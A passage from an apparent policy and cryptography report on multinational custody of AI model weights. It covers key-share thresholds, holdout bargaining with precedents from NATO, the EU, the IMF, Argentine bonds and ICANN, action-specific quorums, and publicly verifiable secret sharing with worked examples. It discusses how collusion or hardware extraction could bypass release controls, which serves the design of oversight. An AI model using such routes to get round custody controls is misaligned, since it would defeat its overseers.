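| 9 of 9 | 0 | 43% | 1.7% |

A threshold of six makes holdouts rare on routine requests, but a founder is pivotal on more than a quarter of controversial ones. The last column falls at high thresholds only because so many other holders refuse that the request would fail even with the founder's share.

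Founders can also create a veto by bargaining together. If the Five Eyes sell their shares only as a package, nobody can unlock the weights under 6-of-9 without them. The other four compete to supply the one remaining share, and the only stable division of the payment gives the Five Eyes all of it. The four can gain a veto too by selling only as a package. Forethought suggests a coalition of the other democracies partly to increase their bargaining power. The prospect of payment therefore gives founders a reason to form the blocs that make a threshold less safe.

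### What Turkey and Hungary obtained

Sweden could join NATO only if every member ratified its application. Turkey delayed for more than a year, accusing Sweden of leniency toward Kurdish militants, and linked its approval to its own purchase of American fighter jets, according to PBS's *Turkey formally ratifies Sweden's NATO membership*. In July 2023 President Erdoğan also demanded that the European Union revive its membership talks with Turkey. Sweden promised to support those talks, along with visa-free travel and a better customs deal, according to the Wilson Center's *Türkiye Moves to Unblock Sweden’s NATO Membership*.

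Turkey approved Sweden's application to join NATO in January 2024, about 20 months after Sweden applied. A legislator from Turkey's ruling party said Sweden had amended its antiterrorism laws, curbed Kurdish militants' finances, extradited a suspect and lifted restrictions on arms sales, according to Newsday. The US government was also preparing to ask Congress to approve a $20 billion sale of F-16s to Turkey, according to JURIST's *Türkiye formally endorses Sweden NATO membership after Erdogan approves parliamentary ratification* (2024). Sweden could not grant much of what Turkey asked for, so a holdout can demand concessions from every state that wants the decision, not just the one most affected.

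Hungary was then the only member that had not ratified Sweden's NATO membership. GPS Daily's *Turkey ratifies Sweden's NATO bid* reports that Hungary had promised not to be last and that the American ambassador publicly called on it to keep its word. Hungary made no formal objection, but its lawmakers resented Swedish criticism of Hungarian democracy. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán invited his Swedish counterpart to "negotiate", and the Atlantic Council's *How close is Sweden to joining NATO after the Turkish parliament’s approval?* suggested that Swedish fighter jets could be part of a deal. In February 2024 the two governments agreed that Hungary would acquire four more of these jets, and three days later its parliament approved Sweden's membership, according to Foreign Policy. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Hungary gave its approval in exchange for the jet deal.

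Admitting a country to the EU also requires unanimity at every stage of the talks. In June 2026 Hungary dropped its veto on the first of six groups of subjects, or *clusters*, in the talks with Ukraine, after securing recognition of its concerns about Ukraine's Hungarian minority (Jarábik, 2026, *Friends on Ukraine’s Terms?*). It then blocked the second and third clusters, including with a veto in September (Euronews, 2026, *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process*). Those two opened on October 13, according to The New Union Post (2026, *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage*). Zoria (2026, *Ukraine’s last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*) reports that Hungary gave way after Ukraine changed its rules on minority languages, and then refused to open the last two clusters.

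By then Orbán had lost power, but the new government kept blocking the last two clusters. It gave no reason, and diplomats thought it was afraid Hungarians would see it as too accommodating to Ukraine (PRO TV Chișinău, *Ungaria renunță la obiecții și permite avansarea negocierilor de aderare la UE*, 2026). On November 20 it withdrew the objection, and all 27 ambassadors agreed to open both clusters, although they still had to set a date (Moldova Suverană, *Pas important pentru parcursul european al R. Moldova și Ucrainei*). The vetoes had delayed Moldova too, because the EU was handling the two applications together. NATO had avoided this problem by admitting Finland in April 2023 without waiting for Sweden (Army Technology).

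EU governments have some ways around a veto. In December 2023 Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to begin talks with Ukraine. Groups of at least nine states can adopt some measures among themselves, though they cannot admit a new member this way. *Passerelle* clauses in the EU treaties allow a switch from unanimity to majority voting on some subjects, but only if every government agrees. None of these methods would replace a missing key share. If a founder whose share is needed leaves the room, or the others go ahead without it, they still cannot decrypt the weights.

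### A holdout that was not demanding anything

In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give emerging economies more votes. The main reform needed 85% of the voting power, so it could not take effect without the United States. The US government had helped design the package, but Congress ignored it for five years, according to the Center for Global Development's *For the IMF Package in the Omnibus Budget, a Sigh of Relief* (2015). Montanino (2015) writes in *Here’s Why Congress’ Decision to Ratify IMF Reform is Important* that every other country had ratified it. Congress approved the package in December 2015, and it took effect the next month.

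The United States had little to lose from the reforms. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) found that they would not increase its total financial commitments and would leave its veto intact. The delay prevented the IMF from completing its next review of members' contributions on time, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 15/20*. Other members could not simply offer concessions in return for Congress's approval, because the administration they negotiated with already supported the reforms. The same could happen with a key share if a founder's law required its legislature to approve each use.

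### Replacing unanimity among bondholders

When a government cannot repay its bonds, it offers to exchange them for new ones worth less. Traditional bonds under New York law let each investor refuse the loss and sue for full payment. Argentina defaulted in 2001, and four years later investors holding about 80% of the debt accepted an average loss of 75% (Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch, *Restructuring sovereign bonds*, 2020). Four hedge funds held out. In February 2016 Argentina agreed to pay them $4.65 billion, or 75% of the principal and interest they claimed (IPS, *Need for an Urgent Revision to Bond Contracts*, 2016). Fully resolving the default took almost 15 years (Guzman, *An Analysis of Argentina's 2001 Default Resolution*).

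Many newer bonds have *collective action clauses*, which let a supermajority, typically two thirds or 75%, bind everyone else. In Fang and colleagues' data on 23 debt restructurings, bonds with these clauses had holdout rates 10 to 20 percentage points lower than comparable bonds without them. But when investors vote separately on each bond, holdouts can buy a blocking minority in a small one. Blocking a 75% vote takes about a quarter of the bond, which has a face value of $125 million for a $500 million bond and $1.25 billion for a $5 billion bond.

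In Greece's 2012 debt restructuring, a single two-thirds vote across the local-law government bonds raised participation from 82.5% to 100%. More than half of the foreign-law bonds with separate votes missed their thresholds. In simulations of three large restructurings, Fang and colleagues found that only a single vote across all bonds would have brought in every bondholder.

Pooling votes lets holders of some bonds force a bad deal on the others, which *The Argentine Collective Action Clause Controversy* (Buchheit and Gulati, 2020) calls the "ganging up problem". The founders would face the same choice with quotas by bloc, which protect a minority from being ignored but let fewer founders block a request.

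### Making a holdout less profitable

Spare shares are the most dependable remedy, because they don't require anyone to keep a promise. Adding a tenth founder while keeping m at six would reduce the chance that a given founder is pivotal on a routine request from 3.3% to 0.7%. It would also give plotters another possible recruit. Extra members help less when one share is compulsory, since nobody else can supply it.

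**Advance commitments** are easy to make but weak, as when Hungary broke its promise to its allies. The founders could strengthen them by setting the same payment for every contribution in advance, or by promising earlier contributors whatever a later holdout gets. Argentina's 2005 exchange included a similar promise for later offers, which made it more expensive to settle with the holdouts. The founders could also send their shares to secure hardware that does not reveal how many have arrived until it has enough. A founder then could not tell from the hardware that its share was the last one needed, although its diplomats might find out by asking.

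Penalties deter a holdout only if it would lose more from them than it expects to gain by refusing. They also require a way to prove who refused and someone able to impose them. Forethought's draft treaty makes enforcing the project's agreements a major decision, which the United States can veto. Automatic penalties would avoid the veto, but they would also punish a government for refusing a release it thought was dangerous, and allowing such refusals is one of the reasons for having a quorum.

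**Linking benefits** to cooperation penalizes a refusal without a separate fine. Forethought's proposal offers members a portion of the project's profits and the ability to buy frontier chips, and the founders could suspend both for a state that withheld its share after a valid vote. The threat of suspension would be weaker against founders with alternatives to the project. Linking also gives a holdout more to bargain with. For example, the Netherlands could respond to a suspension by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, a threat that Forethought lists among the ways to persuade the United States to join.

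### The case for giving members a veto

A holdout's demand for payment can be compensation rather than extortion. If unlocking the weights benefits the others by one unit but leaves one founder 0.2 units worse off, a payment of 0.2 only covers that founder's loss. Without a veto, the others could proceed and pay nothing. In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, unanimity produced more equal divisions, and every participant received something.

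*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) found a similar trade-off among AI models negotiating on behalf of different groups. In 24 cases of conflicting interests, majority rule passed 15 changes, each of which made one group worse off. Unanimity passed only two, and both benefited everyone. But in 26 of 60 later games under unanimity, the models missed a mutually beneficial deal unless the display included extra counts. These experiments illustrate why a small founder might value protection more than speed, though they do not show how governments would behave.

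A state may also insist on a veto as a condition of joining, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council did. A founder asked to host data centers, stop its own frontier training and accept the risk of retaliation might refuse if six others could always overrule it. But states with poor alternatives need a veto most and are least able to insist on one. Giving every state a veto does not solve this, because the patient United States got more than half the value under unanimity in the earlier calculation.

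The founders could offer weaker members a narrower protection than a veto over every decryption, such as a veto over uses of the model directed at their own territory. A holdout would then have far less to bargain with. The narrower veto would work only while the model ran on hardware that enforced it, because a state with a readable copy of the weights could ignore it.

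## Different quorums for different actions

A veto over only some uses of the model is a rule that depends on the action. The founders could go further and set a separate quorum for each action they might take with the weights. Running the model for a day is far less risky than publishing it, so the two need not both require six founders.

### Which actions need a high quorum

An action needs a high quorum if it is hard to undo, can wait, and is much more harmful to approve by mistake than to refuse by mistake. With a 5% chance of collusion and a 10% chance of withholding, the best quorum in the earlier loss calculation was five if a mistaken approval was 1.4 to 232 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, six if it was 232 to about 39,700 times as bad, and seven above that.

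The quorums in this table are illustrative, because the stakes behind them are judgments.

| Action | Can the founders undo it? | Urgency | Harm from a mistaken approval | Harm from a mistaken refusal | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model under agreed limits | Yes, at the next session | Hours or days | One session of misuse | One session of lost access | 5 of 9 |
| Copy the weights to a new site that can decrypt them | Not if the site leaks them | Weeks | A permanent leak | Less capacity, fewer backups | 7 of 9 |
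| Release readable weights | No | Usually low | Permanent loss of control | Delay until another vote | 7 of 9 |
| Update the weights | Yes, if they keep the old version | Days or weeks | Bad answers until they restore it | An outdated model | 6 of 9 |
| Update the program that runs them | Not if it leaks the weights | Hours, for a security flaw | A permanent leak | A known flaw stays open | 7 of 9 |
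| Suspend use | Yes | Minutes or hours | A few days of lost access | Misuse continues | 4 of 9, for three days |
| Destroy the weights | Only by training again | Low, once use has stopped | Loss of the model | A locked model still exists | 6 of 9 |
| Replace a holder | Partly, since old shares may survive | Weeks | A shift of power between blocs | A missing share stays missing | 7 of 9 |
| Change a quorum | Partly | Low | Any other protection may fail | An outdated rule | 7 of 9 |

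Releasing the weights is the only action that requires a quorum of seven because of its own stakes. The other actions with that quorum could each become an indirect way to release the weights, so they need to be at least as difficult to authorize as a release.

Compared with a 6-of-9 quorum for every action, this arrangement appears to improve both access and safety. Requests to run the model fail about one ninth as often, and an improper release is about 45 times less likely. But both improvements depend on hardware that can enforce the difference between running the model and releasing it.

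### Enforcing several quorums

Plain secret sharing can't enforce different quorums for different actions. If five founders can rebuild a key to run the model, they can use the same key to publish the weights. Encrypting a second copy of the weights under a different key does not help, because five founders could still decrypt the first copy.

The secure hardware can instead hold a compulsory part of the key, like the American number in the treaty example, while the founders split the rest with a 5-of-9 threshold. Five founders can then run the model, but only on that hardware. For releases, the founders separately split the whole key with a 7-of-9 threshold, so each founder keeps two shares, one from each split.

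**Signed orders** are more flexible. The hardware stores the whole weight key and a list of quorums, and each founder has a key for signing orders. An order specifies the action, the model version, the site, the limits on use, a serial number and an expiry date. The hardware counts the valid signatures and rejects orders with reused serial numbers. Unlike a plain key share, hardware with a reliable clock could also lower a quorum after 60 days, as Intelsat's voting rules did.

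Someone who breaks into hardware that relies only on signed orders needs no founders to get the weights, but with a split key they still need five. The founders could therefore use a split key to separate running the model from releasing the weights, and signed orders for the other actions.

Even a split key gives less protection than 6-of-9 if the hardware is likely to fail. Plotters who extract the hardware's part of the key need only five founders instead of seven. Let h be the probability that they can extract it. If each of the nine founders independently has a 5% chance of colluding, an improper release becomes more likely than under plain 6-of-9 once h exceeds about 3.4%. The government of the country hosting the machine would probably have a higher chance than that of extracting the key part from hardware available in 2026. Until tamper resistance improves, the founders should not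 set the quorum for running the model below the quorum they would accept for releasing it.

### The easiest route sets the real quorum

If a release needs six founders but five can change that rule, the real quorum for a release is five. It is also five if five founders can move the weights to a site where five signatures are enough. To find the real quorum for an action, the founders should list every sequence of steps that leads to it, note the largest quorum in each sequence, and take the smallest of those numbers:

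real quorum = min over routes (max over steps in the route)

Suppose a careless agreement requires seven founders for a release, six to change a quorum or copy the weights to a new site, and five for everything else.

| Route to readable weights | Founders needed |
|---|---|
| Approve a release | 7 |
| Lower the release quorum to five, then approve a release | 6 |
| Copy the weights to a site that accepts five signatures, then release them there | 6 |
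| Replace two opponents with allies, then approve a release | 5 |
| Install a program that outputs the weights, then run it | 5 |

The seven-founder rule gives no more protection than a five-founder rule, because the Five Eyes could install the new program and release the weights without any of the other four founders.

If the rules name particular states, the founders have to compare which groups of states can approve each action, rather than how many states must approve it. If a release requires the American share but a program update does not, the other eight states can use an update to bypass the American veto.

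The remedy is to require at least as many founders to change a protection as to take the action it prevents. This makes repairs harder, because with a quorum of seven, any three founders can block the replacement of a holder that has lost its share. The founders could let five of them issue a new share to the same state, since this would not change who holds power, provided they agree on who represents that state.

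A 90-day delay on every change would give an outvoted founder time to object and a government that had approved the change time to reconsider. The delay would work only for changes that the hardware controls, because any group with enough shares to rebuild the key can do so immediately.

### New ways to deny access

The same reasoning applies to blocking use of the model. If five founders can approve a session, blocking it takes five refusals. A suspension quorum of four lets a smaller group stop the model, and MacAskill's kill switches would let any founder stop it if each leader could use them alone.

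Suppose any 30% of the holders could turn the model off, which in practice means three of nine. If each founder has a 5% chance of supporting a needless suspension and a 10% chance of failing to support a justified one, three is the best quorum when a missed suspension is between 126 and about 21,500 times as bad as a needless one. Four is best when the ratio is between about 0.7 and 126. But founders may support a needless suspension more readily than an improper release, because a suspension looks cautious and does no permanent damage. If each has a 20% chance of supporting a needless suspension, a quorum of three would stop the model needlessly on 26% of occasions and a quorum of four on 9%. Three is then the best quorum only if a missed suspension is at least 2,900 times as bad as a needless one.

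A time limit makes a low quorum less dangerous. Four founders could suspend the model for three days, after which it would resume unless five agreed to extend the suspension. This would give those five no new power, since they could already stop all use by refusing to approve sessions. The agreement would also have to stop four founders from ordering a new suspension every three days. If each founder could sign only one suspension a month, four hostile founders could stop the model for at most three days in thirty. Those three days could still be disastrous if the others needed the model to respond to a cyberattack.

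The default when a suspension ends matters as much as the quorum for starting one. If restarting the model required a new vote by six founders, four founders could keep it off indefinitely.

Destruction is harder to restrict. Even if the rules require six signatures for it, five founders can make the model permanently unusable by erasing their shares of the split key described above, because the remaining four can neither run nor release the model. If the hardware stores the whole key instead, founders that refuse to sign can only pause the model, and a later government can reverse that decision. A host government could still destroy the hardware, so the founders would need working copies in several countries.

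A suspension order also has to reach the hardware. The host government could cut the connection and keep using the model under its last approval. Approvals that expire quickly unless the founders renew them would prevent this, but then anyone who can block a renewal can deny access.

### Expiring rules for AI chips

In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine this problem for AI chips rather than weights. In their design, a tamper-resistant processor on each chip enforces rules that states have agreed on. The states update the rules by signing new software for the processor.

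In the simplest version, a small group of *approvers*, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update. This makes abuse difficult, but the approver most willing to take risks can veto any new restriction. Adding approvers makes such a veto more likely and slows agreement. Smaller states could share one approver.

The alternative is to require k of n votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block an update alone, since the others might otherwise slow down the kind of chip that one state mainly uses, or force a leading developer to share its technology. They give the number of votes needed to block as n − k, but it is actually n − k + 1, or four under a six-of-nine rule. They also note that states might accept being outvoted as a protection against concentrated power, if they are uncertain enough about which of them the rule would constrain.

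Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, to make users install the latest version. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, the chips would lock, and any approver could demand concessions in exchange for its signature. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

If the quorum for extensions is low, a few approvers could join the others in signing stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for use in their own data centers. One remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in hardware that numbers its signatures and blocks the signing of two conflicting versions. A high quorum brings back the threat of a lockout. With three approvers and a majority rule, two can refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third.

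The nine founders could use the same approach for the limits on running the model. Suppose they require seven signatures to change the limits and five to extend the existing ones. Any group of seven shares at least three founders with any group of five. Even if two founders are hostile, at least one honest founder will be in both groups and will refuse to extend limits it has already voted to replace.

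However, extensions preserve access along with any mistakes in the existing limits. Three founders could prevent the other six from tightening those limits, and five could keep renewing them despite new evidence of danger. A suspension by four founders would give them only a short time to persuade the others.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a permanent baseline that would allow small-scale computing. States would then have less to fear from losing a vote. However, the baseline would be technically difficult to include in early versions. The founders' equivalent would be a short list of low-risk uses that continue when everything else has expired.

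### The internet's root key

ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses, already uses different quorums for different actions with the root key of the domain name system. This system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers detect forged entries. The signatures form a chain that starts with the root key, which ICANN keeps in secure hardware at two facilities, in Virginia and California.

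IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), from the ICANN function that manages the DNS root zone, requires three of seven outside officers to activate the hardware that holds the root key at either site. Recovering the key that protects the backups takes five of seven other people, each holding one share. The policy does not explain the difference, but it fits the principle of requiring higher quorums for actions that are harder to undo. The activated hardware produces signatures that last at most 21 days, while anyone with the recovered key and a backup could copy the root key itself.

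Three officers may be able to bypass the five-person quorum, because they can activate another working device and the policy lets staff restore the backup key from it.

The officers and share holders represent the internet's technical community rather than governments, and they cannot work for ICANN, its operating affiliate or Verisign, the company that publishes the root records. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 of them from 17 countries. The seven officers at each facility come from seven countries. Two of the seven share holders are from the United States, and the others are from China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, and Trinidad and Tobago. Despite this diversity, the US government has physical power over the hardware because both facilities are in the United States.

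*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, published by the US government in 2008, was closer to multinational custody because it would have split the root key itself among several organizations. In the system ICANN uses, each officer holds only a metal key to a safe deposit box inside the facility. The box holds a smartcard that activates the hardware, and all the smartcards have the same published PIN. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the boxes if the officers are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. The real quorum of outside officers is therefore zero, because they cannot physically prevent misuse. Filming, auditors and the division of duties among staff only make it easier to detect.

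The pandemic tested this exception. ICANN normally holds a signing ceremony every three months, and without one the signatures would have started to fail in July 2020. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options:

- hold the April ceremony as planned
- use only officers based in the United States
- use only staff near the California facility
- stop signing the root, with a "high risk of widespread outages"

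A 3-of-7 quorum tolerates four absences, but travel restrictions affected nearly everyone at once. Only three of the Virginia facility's seven officers lived in the United States, so the second option would have failed if one of them fell ill.

ICANN chose the staff-only ceremony. According to The Register (2020), staff considered drilling the boxes open but instead asked officers to send their keys in tamper-evident bags. Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says* that four officers did so and watched remotely while employees stood in for them. Myasoedov had objected on a mailing list for network operators that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the system.

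The staff also produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists no further ceremony until February 2021. The extra signatures protected the internet against another missed ceremony, but they meant that the officers could not withhold approval during that time. Founders who approved months of model sessions in advance would give up the same control, unless they could still suspend those sessions.

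ICANN replaced the root key for the second time on October 11, 2026, when a key it had generated in April 2024 and published in January 2025 began signing. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned, though some systems had reportedly been affected. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027 and delete it in April. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) allows the operators to postpone or reverse each stage until revocation, so the irreversible steps come last.

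The founders could also replace a holder or destroy the weights in stages, with a long reversible period before anyone erases a share. But they could not revoke a weight key as ICANN revokes a signing key. Revoking a signing key works because other computers stop accepting its signatures, whereas an old weight key will still decrypt any surviving copy of the file it encrypted.

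## Proving publicly which state withheld its share

When a request falls short of its quorum, the founders that contributed need to know which ones did not, so they can penalize a holdout, replace a lost share or stop relying on an ally. They cannot reliably find this out with plain Shamir sharing, because a wrong key does not show whose share was false or whether the dealer issued a bad one. *Publicly verifiable secret sharing* (PVSS) lets anyone check for both problems, including people and governments that hold no share.

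### From private checks to public ones

Cryptographers introduced verifiable secret sharing in 1985 to protect honest holders against a cheating dealer. Stadler (1996) notes in *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* that anyone could check the shares in the first such scheme, but not in later ones. In Feldman's *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, the dealer sends each holder its share privately and publishes values that the holder can test it against. Each holder then knows that its own share is good, but not whether the others are, and it will need them to recover the key.

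Stadler's solution publishes every share, encrypted so that only its holder can read it, with a proof that the encrypted value is correct. Anyone can check the proof, even before the holders have collected their shares. He intended it partly for key escrow, where a network provider could confirm, without reading a message, that designated agents would be able to decrypt it. However, the proof was slow. Each round catches a cheating dealer only half the time, so the dealer has to prepare about 100 rounds for each share.

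In *A Simple Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing Scheme*, Schoenmakers (1999) removed the repeated rounds and estimated that his scheme was 25 to 50 times faster than a rival from the year before. He also required each holder to prove that the share it contributes is correct.

### Schoenmakers' scheme step by step

The scheme uses a *group*, a set of numbers that can be multiplied together without leaving the set. Raising an element to a power is easy, but finding the power, called the *discrete logarithm*, from the result is infeasible if the group is large enough. The group has a prime number Q of elements. Two of them, g and G, are public, but nobody knows what power of one gives the other.

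The main tool is a proof by Chaum and Pedersen that two numbers have the same discrete logarithm. Suppose h₁ = g₁^α and h₂ = g₂^α, and the prover wants to show this without revealing α. It picks a random w and publishes

a₁ = g₁^w and a₂ = g₂^w

It then receives a random challenge c and replies with

r = w − αc (mod Q)

The verifier accepts if

a₁ = g₁^r · h₁^c and a₂ = g₂^r · h₂^c

An honest prover always passes, because the αc in r cancels the αc in h^c. If the two logarithms differ, at most one value of c would let the prover pass, so a cheating prover succeeds about once in Q attempts. The prover computes c as a hash of the published values, so no live verifier is needed and anyone can check the proof years later.

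The scheme has five steps:

1. Each holder i picks a private key xᵢ and registers the public key yᵢ = G^xᵢ.
2. The dealer picks a random polynomial f of degree m − 1, with coefficients s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁, and publishes the *commitments* C₀ = g^s and Cⱼ = g^aⱼ. These fix the polynomial without revealing it.
3. The dealer publishes each holder's encrypted share, Yᵢ = yᵢ^f(i). From the commitments anyone can compute Xᵢ = C₀ · C₁^i · C₂^(i²) · …, which equals g^f(i). The dealer proves that Xᵢ to the base g and Yᵢ to the base yᵢ have the same logarithm, so Yᵢ must contain the value of the polynomial at i.
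4. To contribute, a holder computes its share Sᵢ = Yᵢ^(1/xᵢ), which equals G^f(i). It proves that yᵢ to the base G and Yᵢ to the base Sᵢ have the same logarithm, namely its private key.
5. Anyone with m correct shares multiplies them together, each raised to the coefficient λᵢ = ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ j/(j − i) from Shamir's formula. The result is ∏ᵢ Sᵢ^λᵢ = G^s.

The holders recover G^s rather than a key of the dealer's choosing. To protect an existing weight key K, the dealer also publishes

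U = K ⊕ H(G^s)

where H is a hash function and ⊕ compares two strings of bits, giving 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same operation to U and H(G^s) gives back K.

For a 6-of-9 threshold, the dealer publishes 15 group elements and ten ordinary numbers, besides U. On a 384-bit elliptic curve, a common type of group, these take up about 1.2 kilobytes. Later schemes are mostly more efficient when there are many participants. SCRAPE, by Ignacio Cascudo and Bernardo David (2017), makes the work of checking the shares grow in proportion to n instead of n times m, which would save nine founders almost no computation.

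### The toy key with public proofs

This example reuses the toy line f(x) = 7 + 5x modulo 13, with 7 now as the random number s. The group consists of the 13 different remainders left when powers of 16 are divided by 53. Let g = 16 and G = 15. The dealer publishes C₀ = 16⁷ = 49 and C₁ = 16⁵ = 24, both modulo 53. Suppose the three holders have private keys 2, 3 and 5.

| Holder | Public key yᵢ | Xᵢ, from the commitments | Encrypted share Yᵢ | Decrypted share Sᵢ |
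|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 10 | 49 | 46 |
| 2 | 36 | 28 | 46 | 10 |
| 3 | 44 | 36 | 24 | 16 |

Holders 1 and 3 have coefficients 3/2 and −1/2, which are 8 and 6 modulo 13. They recover 46⁸ · 16⁶ = 44 · 13 = 42, which equals 15⁷.

To prove that 46 is the right share, holder 1 picks w = 4 and publishes 15⁴ = 10 and 46⁴ = 16. If the challenge is 3, the holder replies with 4 − 2 · 3 = −2, which is 11 modulo 13. Anyone can check that 15¹¹ · 13³ = 10 and 46¹¹ · 49³ = 16. With only 13 possible challenges, a cheating holder would pass about once in 13 tries, but in a group of the size used in practice the chance is negligible.

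### What the proofs establish

If every proof is valid, the dealer issued consistent shares and each holder contributed the share it received. A holder cannot blame the dealer for a bad share, and nobody can accuse an honest holder of submitting one. The founders can also identify and discard false shares.

*Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing and Its Use in Threshold Cryptography* (Schoenmakers, 2020) describes the aim of the proofs as showing that all the shares are consistent with a unique secret. The proofs do not establish that the key opens the model. A dishonest dealer could publish a U that contains a useless number, or encrypt the wrong file. The founders would have to test the key on the real file, on hardware they all trust, before the developer deletes its own copy.

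A missing share is harder to interpret than a false one. The public record shows which founder did not contribute, but refusal, a lost private key, a cyberattack and a blocked message all look the same in it. In the cryptologists' failed election, everyone could see whose decryption share was missing, but the record could not confirm that he had lost his key, because nobody can prove that they have no hidden copy. The association could reasonably take a respected colleague's word because it could repeat the election, but governments with a model at stake would be more suspicious.

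### Narrowing the doubt about a missing share

A custody agreement could require every founding state to answer a request by a deadline, either with its share or with a signed refusal. Silence would then be a breach whatever its cause. Silence is easier to prove than deliberate withholding, but this rule would also penalize states that couldn't answer because they were attacked, so the penalty should be mild and extensions easy to get.

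All the answers would go into a public log that founders can add to but not delete from. A single operator could drop an ally's contribution and make the ally look disloyal, so each founder should keep a copy of the log and sign a receipt for every entry it accepts. If at most two founders are hostile, a founder with receipts from three others can show that at least one honest operator received the founder's share.

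The founders could also run drills to check that each of them still has its key. In Schoenmakers' scheme, contributing a share does not expose the holder's private key, so holders can reuse their keys. Every month, a dealer could split a worthless random number into shares and have each founder decrypt its share in public. A founder that passed a drill could not plausibly claim later that it had lost its key before that drill.

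| Entry in the log | What it rules out | What may still explain a missing share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful drill the day before | A key lost earlier | A new outage, an attack, a blocked message or refusal |
| Signed receipt for the request | A request that never arrived | An outage, an attack, a blocked reply or refusal |
| Receipts for the share from three other founders | Withholding | Nothing, since a log operator dropped the share |
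| Signed refusal | An outage or blocked message | Refusal, or theft of the founder's signing key |

Suppose a founder fails to contribute to 10% of requests: 2% because it refuses, 6% because of technical failures and 2% because messages are blocked. A missing share then has only a 20% chance of being a refusal. If a successful drill the day before reduces technical failures to 1% of requests, the chance rises to 40%. If a receipt for the request also reduces blocked messages to 0.5%, it rises to 57%. A 57% chance is still weak grounds for sanctions. A government that wants to refuse quietly can also leave the receipt unsigned and blame its network.

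The operators should keep contributions sealed until the deadline and then publish them all at once, so that a founder holding out for payment cannot see in the log that only one more share is needed.

### Giving a share to one recipient

In Schoenmakers' original scheme, holders publish their decrypted shares. This suits an election, where everyone should learn the result, but with model weights it would let anyone combine six published shares, recover the weight key from U and decrypt any copy of the file. If the founders instead send their shares privately, outsiders can't see who contributed.

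The remedy is for each founder to encrypt its share again, this time to an authorized recipient such as a secure processor, and to publish the result with a proof. Let the recipient's private key be z and its public key R = G^z. Holder i picks a random number r and publishes

A = G^r and B = Sᵢ · R^r

The recipient recovers the share as Sᵢ = B/A^z. To show that the right share is inside, the holder proves that it knows two numbers x and v for which

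yᵢ = G^x, A^x = G^v and Yᵢ = B^x/R^v

The first equation forces x to be the holder's private key. The second forces v to equal r · x. The third then holds only if B contains the share that the dealer issued. The proof is a slightly longer version of the Chaum–Pedersen proof, and it reveals neither x nor v.

In the toy example, suppose the recipient's private key is 4, so R = 15⁴ = 10. Holder 1 picks r = 6 and publishes A = 24 and B = 28. The recipient computes 24⁴ = 49 and divides 28 by it, which gives 46, the correct share. Everyone else can check the equations using the proof, which keeps x = 2 and v = 12 hidden.

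The log also protects the founders against a dishonest recipient. If it holds six valid encrypted shares and the hardware still does not run the model, the fault lies with the hardware or the country that hosts it. The log cannot show what the recipient does with the key afterward.

Schoenmakers describes another way to designate a recipient, in which the dealer publishes R^s when it issues the shares and proves that the exponent matches the one in C₀. This suits escrowed messages, which the addressee should be able to read without help. In custody it would be a back door, because the recipient could compute G^s immediately, without any founder's consent.

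### Threshold decryption and identifiable abort

*Threshold decryption* gives similar evidence. The holders jointly create one public key h = g^x, and each keeps a share xᵢ of the private key x, which nobody ever sees in full. A developer encrypts the weight key K as A = g^r and B = K · h^r. Each holder contributes Dᵢ = A^xᵢ with a proof of equal logarithms, and any m contributions combine to give A^x and therefore K = B/A^x. A false contribution fails verification, and observers can see that a contribution is missing but not why, as in PVSS. Holders would again have to encrypt their contributions for the recipient.

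The two methods differ mainly in their setup. Threshold decryption requires the holders to exchange several rounds of messages to create the joint key, and in principle to repeat the process whenever a holder joins or leaves. PVSS only requires each holder to have a registered public key. Schoenmakers therefore recommends PVSS for small elections or changing groups, and threshold decryption for large elections. The nine founders are a small group, but they would probably issue many model versions. With threshold decryption, a developer can encrypt each new version's key to the existing joint key without involving the founders. With PVSS, the developer would have to deal new shares each time, though this would add only about a kilobyte per version.

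If the founders compute on shares of the model itself, they need a protocol with *identifiable abort*, which either produces the answer or lets all the honest participants agree on at least one participant that caused the failure. They can then exclude that participant and restart. Three saboteurs acting one at a time might ruin three runs, wasting about 50 minutes if each answer takes 17. The guarantee is strongest against false messages. For silent participants, it depends on a known limit to delays, and a protocol designed for one kind of network may fail on another. *Verifiable Secret Sharing Simplified* (Das, Xiang and colleagues) notes that many existing sharing protocols are not publicly verifiable or do not terminate properly when delays have no limit.

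### Private collusion leaves no trace

Six founders who want to release the model improperly can bypass the log by decrypting their shares and combining them in private to rebuild the key. The public record would look the same as if they had done nothing, so an empty log is no evidence that they haven't colluded. PVSS makes founders accountable for withholding shares but does almost nothing about collusion, which is usually more harmful.

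*Traceable secret sharing*, which Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan introduced in 2021, addresses one kind of collusion. Fewer than m holders who want to sell their shares without being caught could build a device or program that contains those shares in disguised form and outputs the key once the buyer supplies the rest of the m shares. An investigator who obtains the device or program can identify whose shares it contains.

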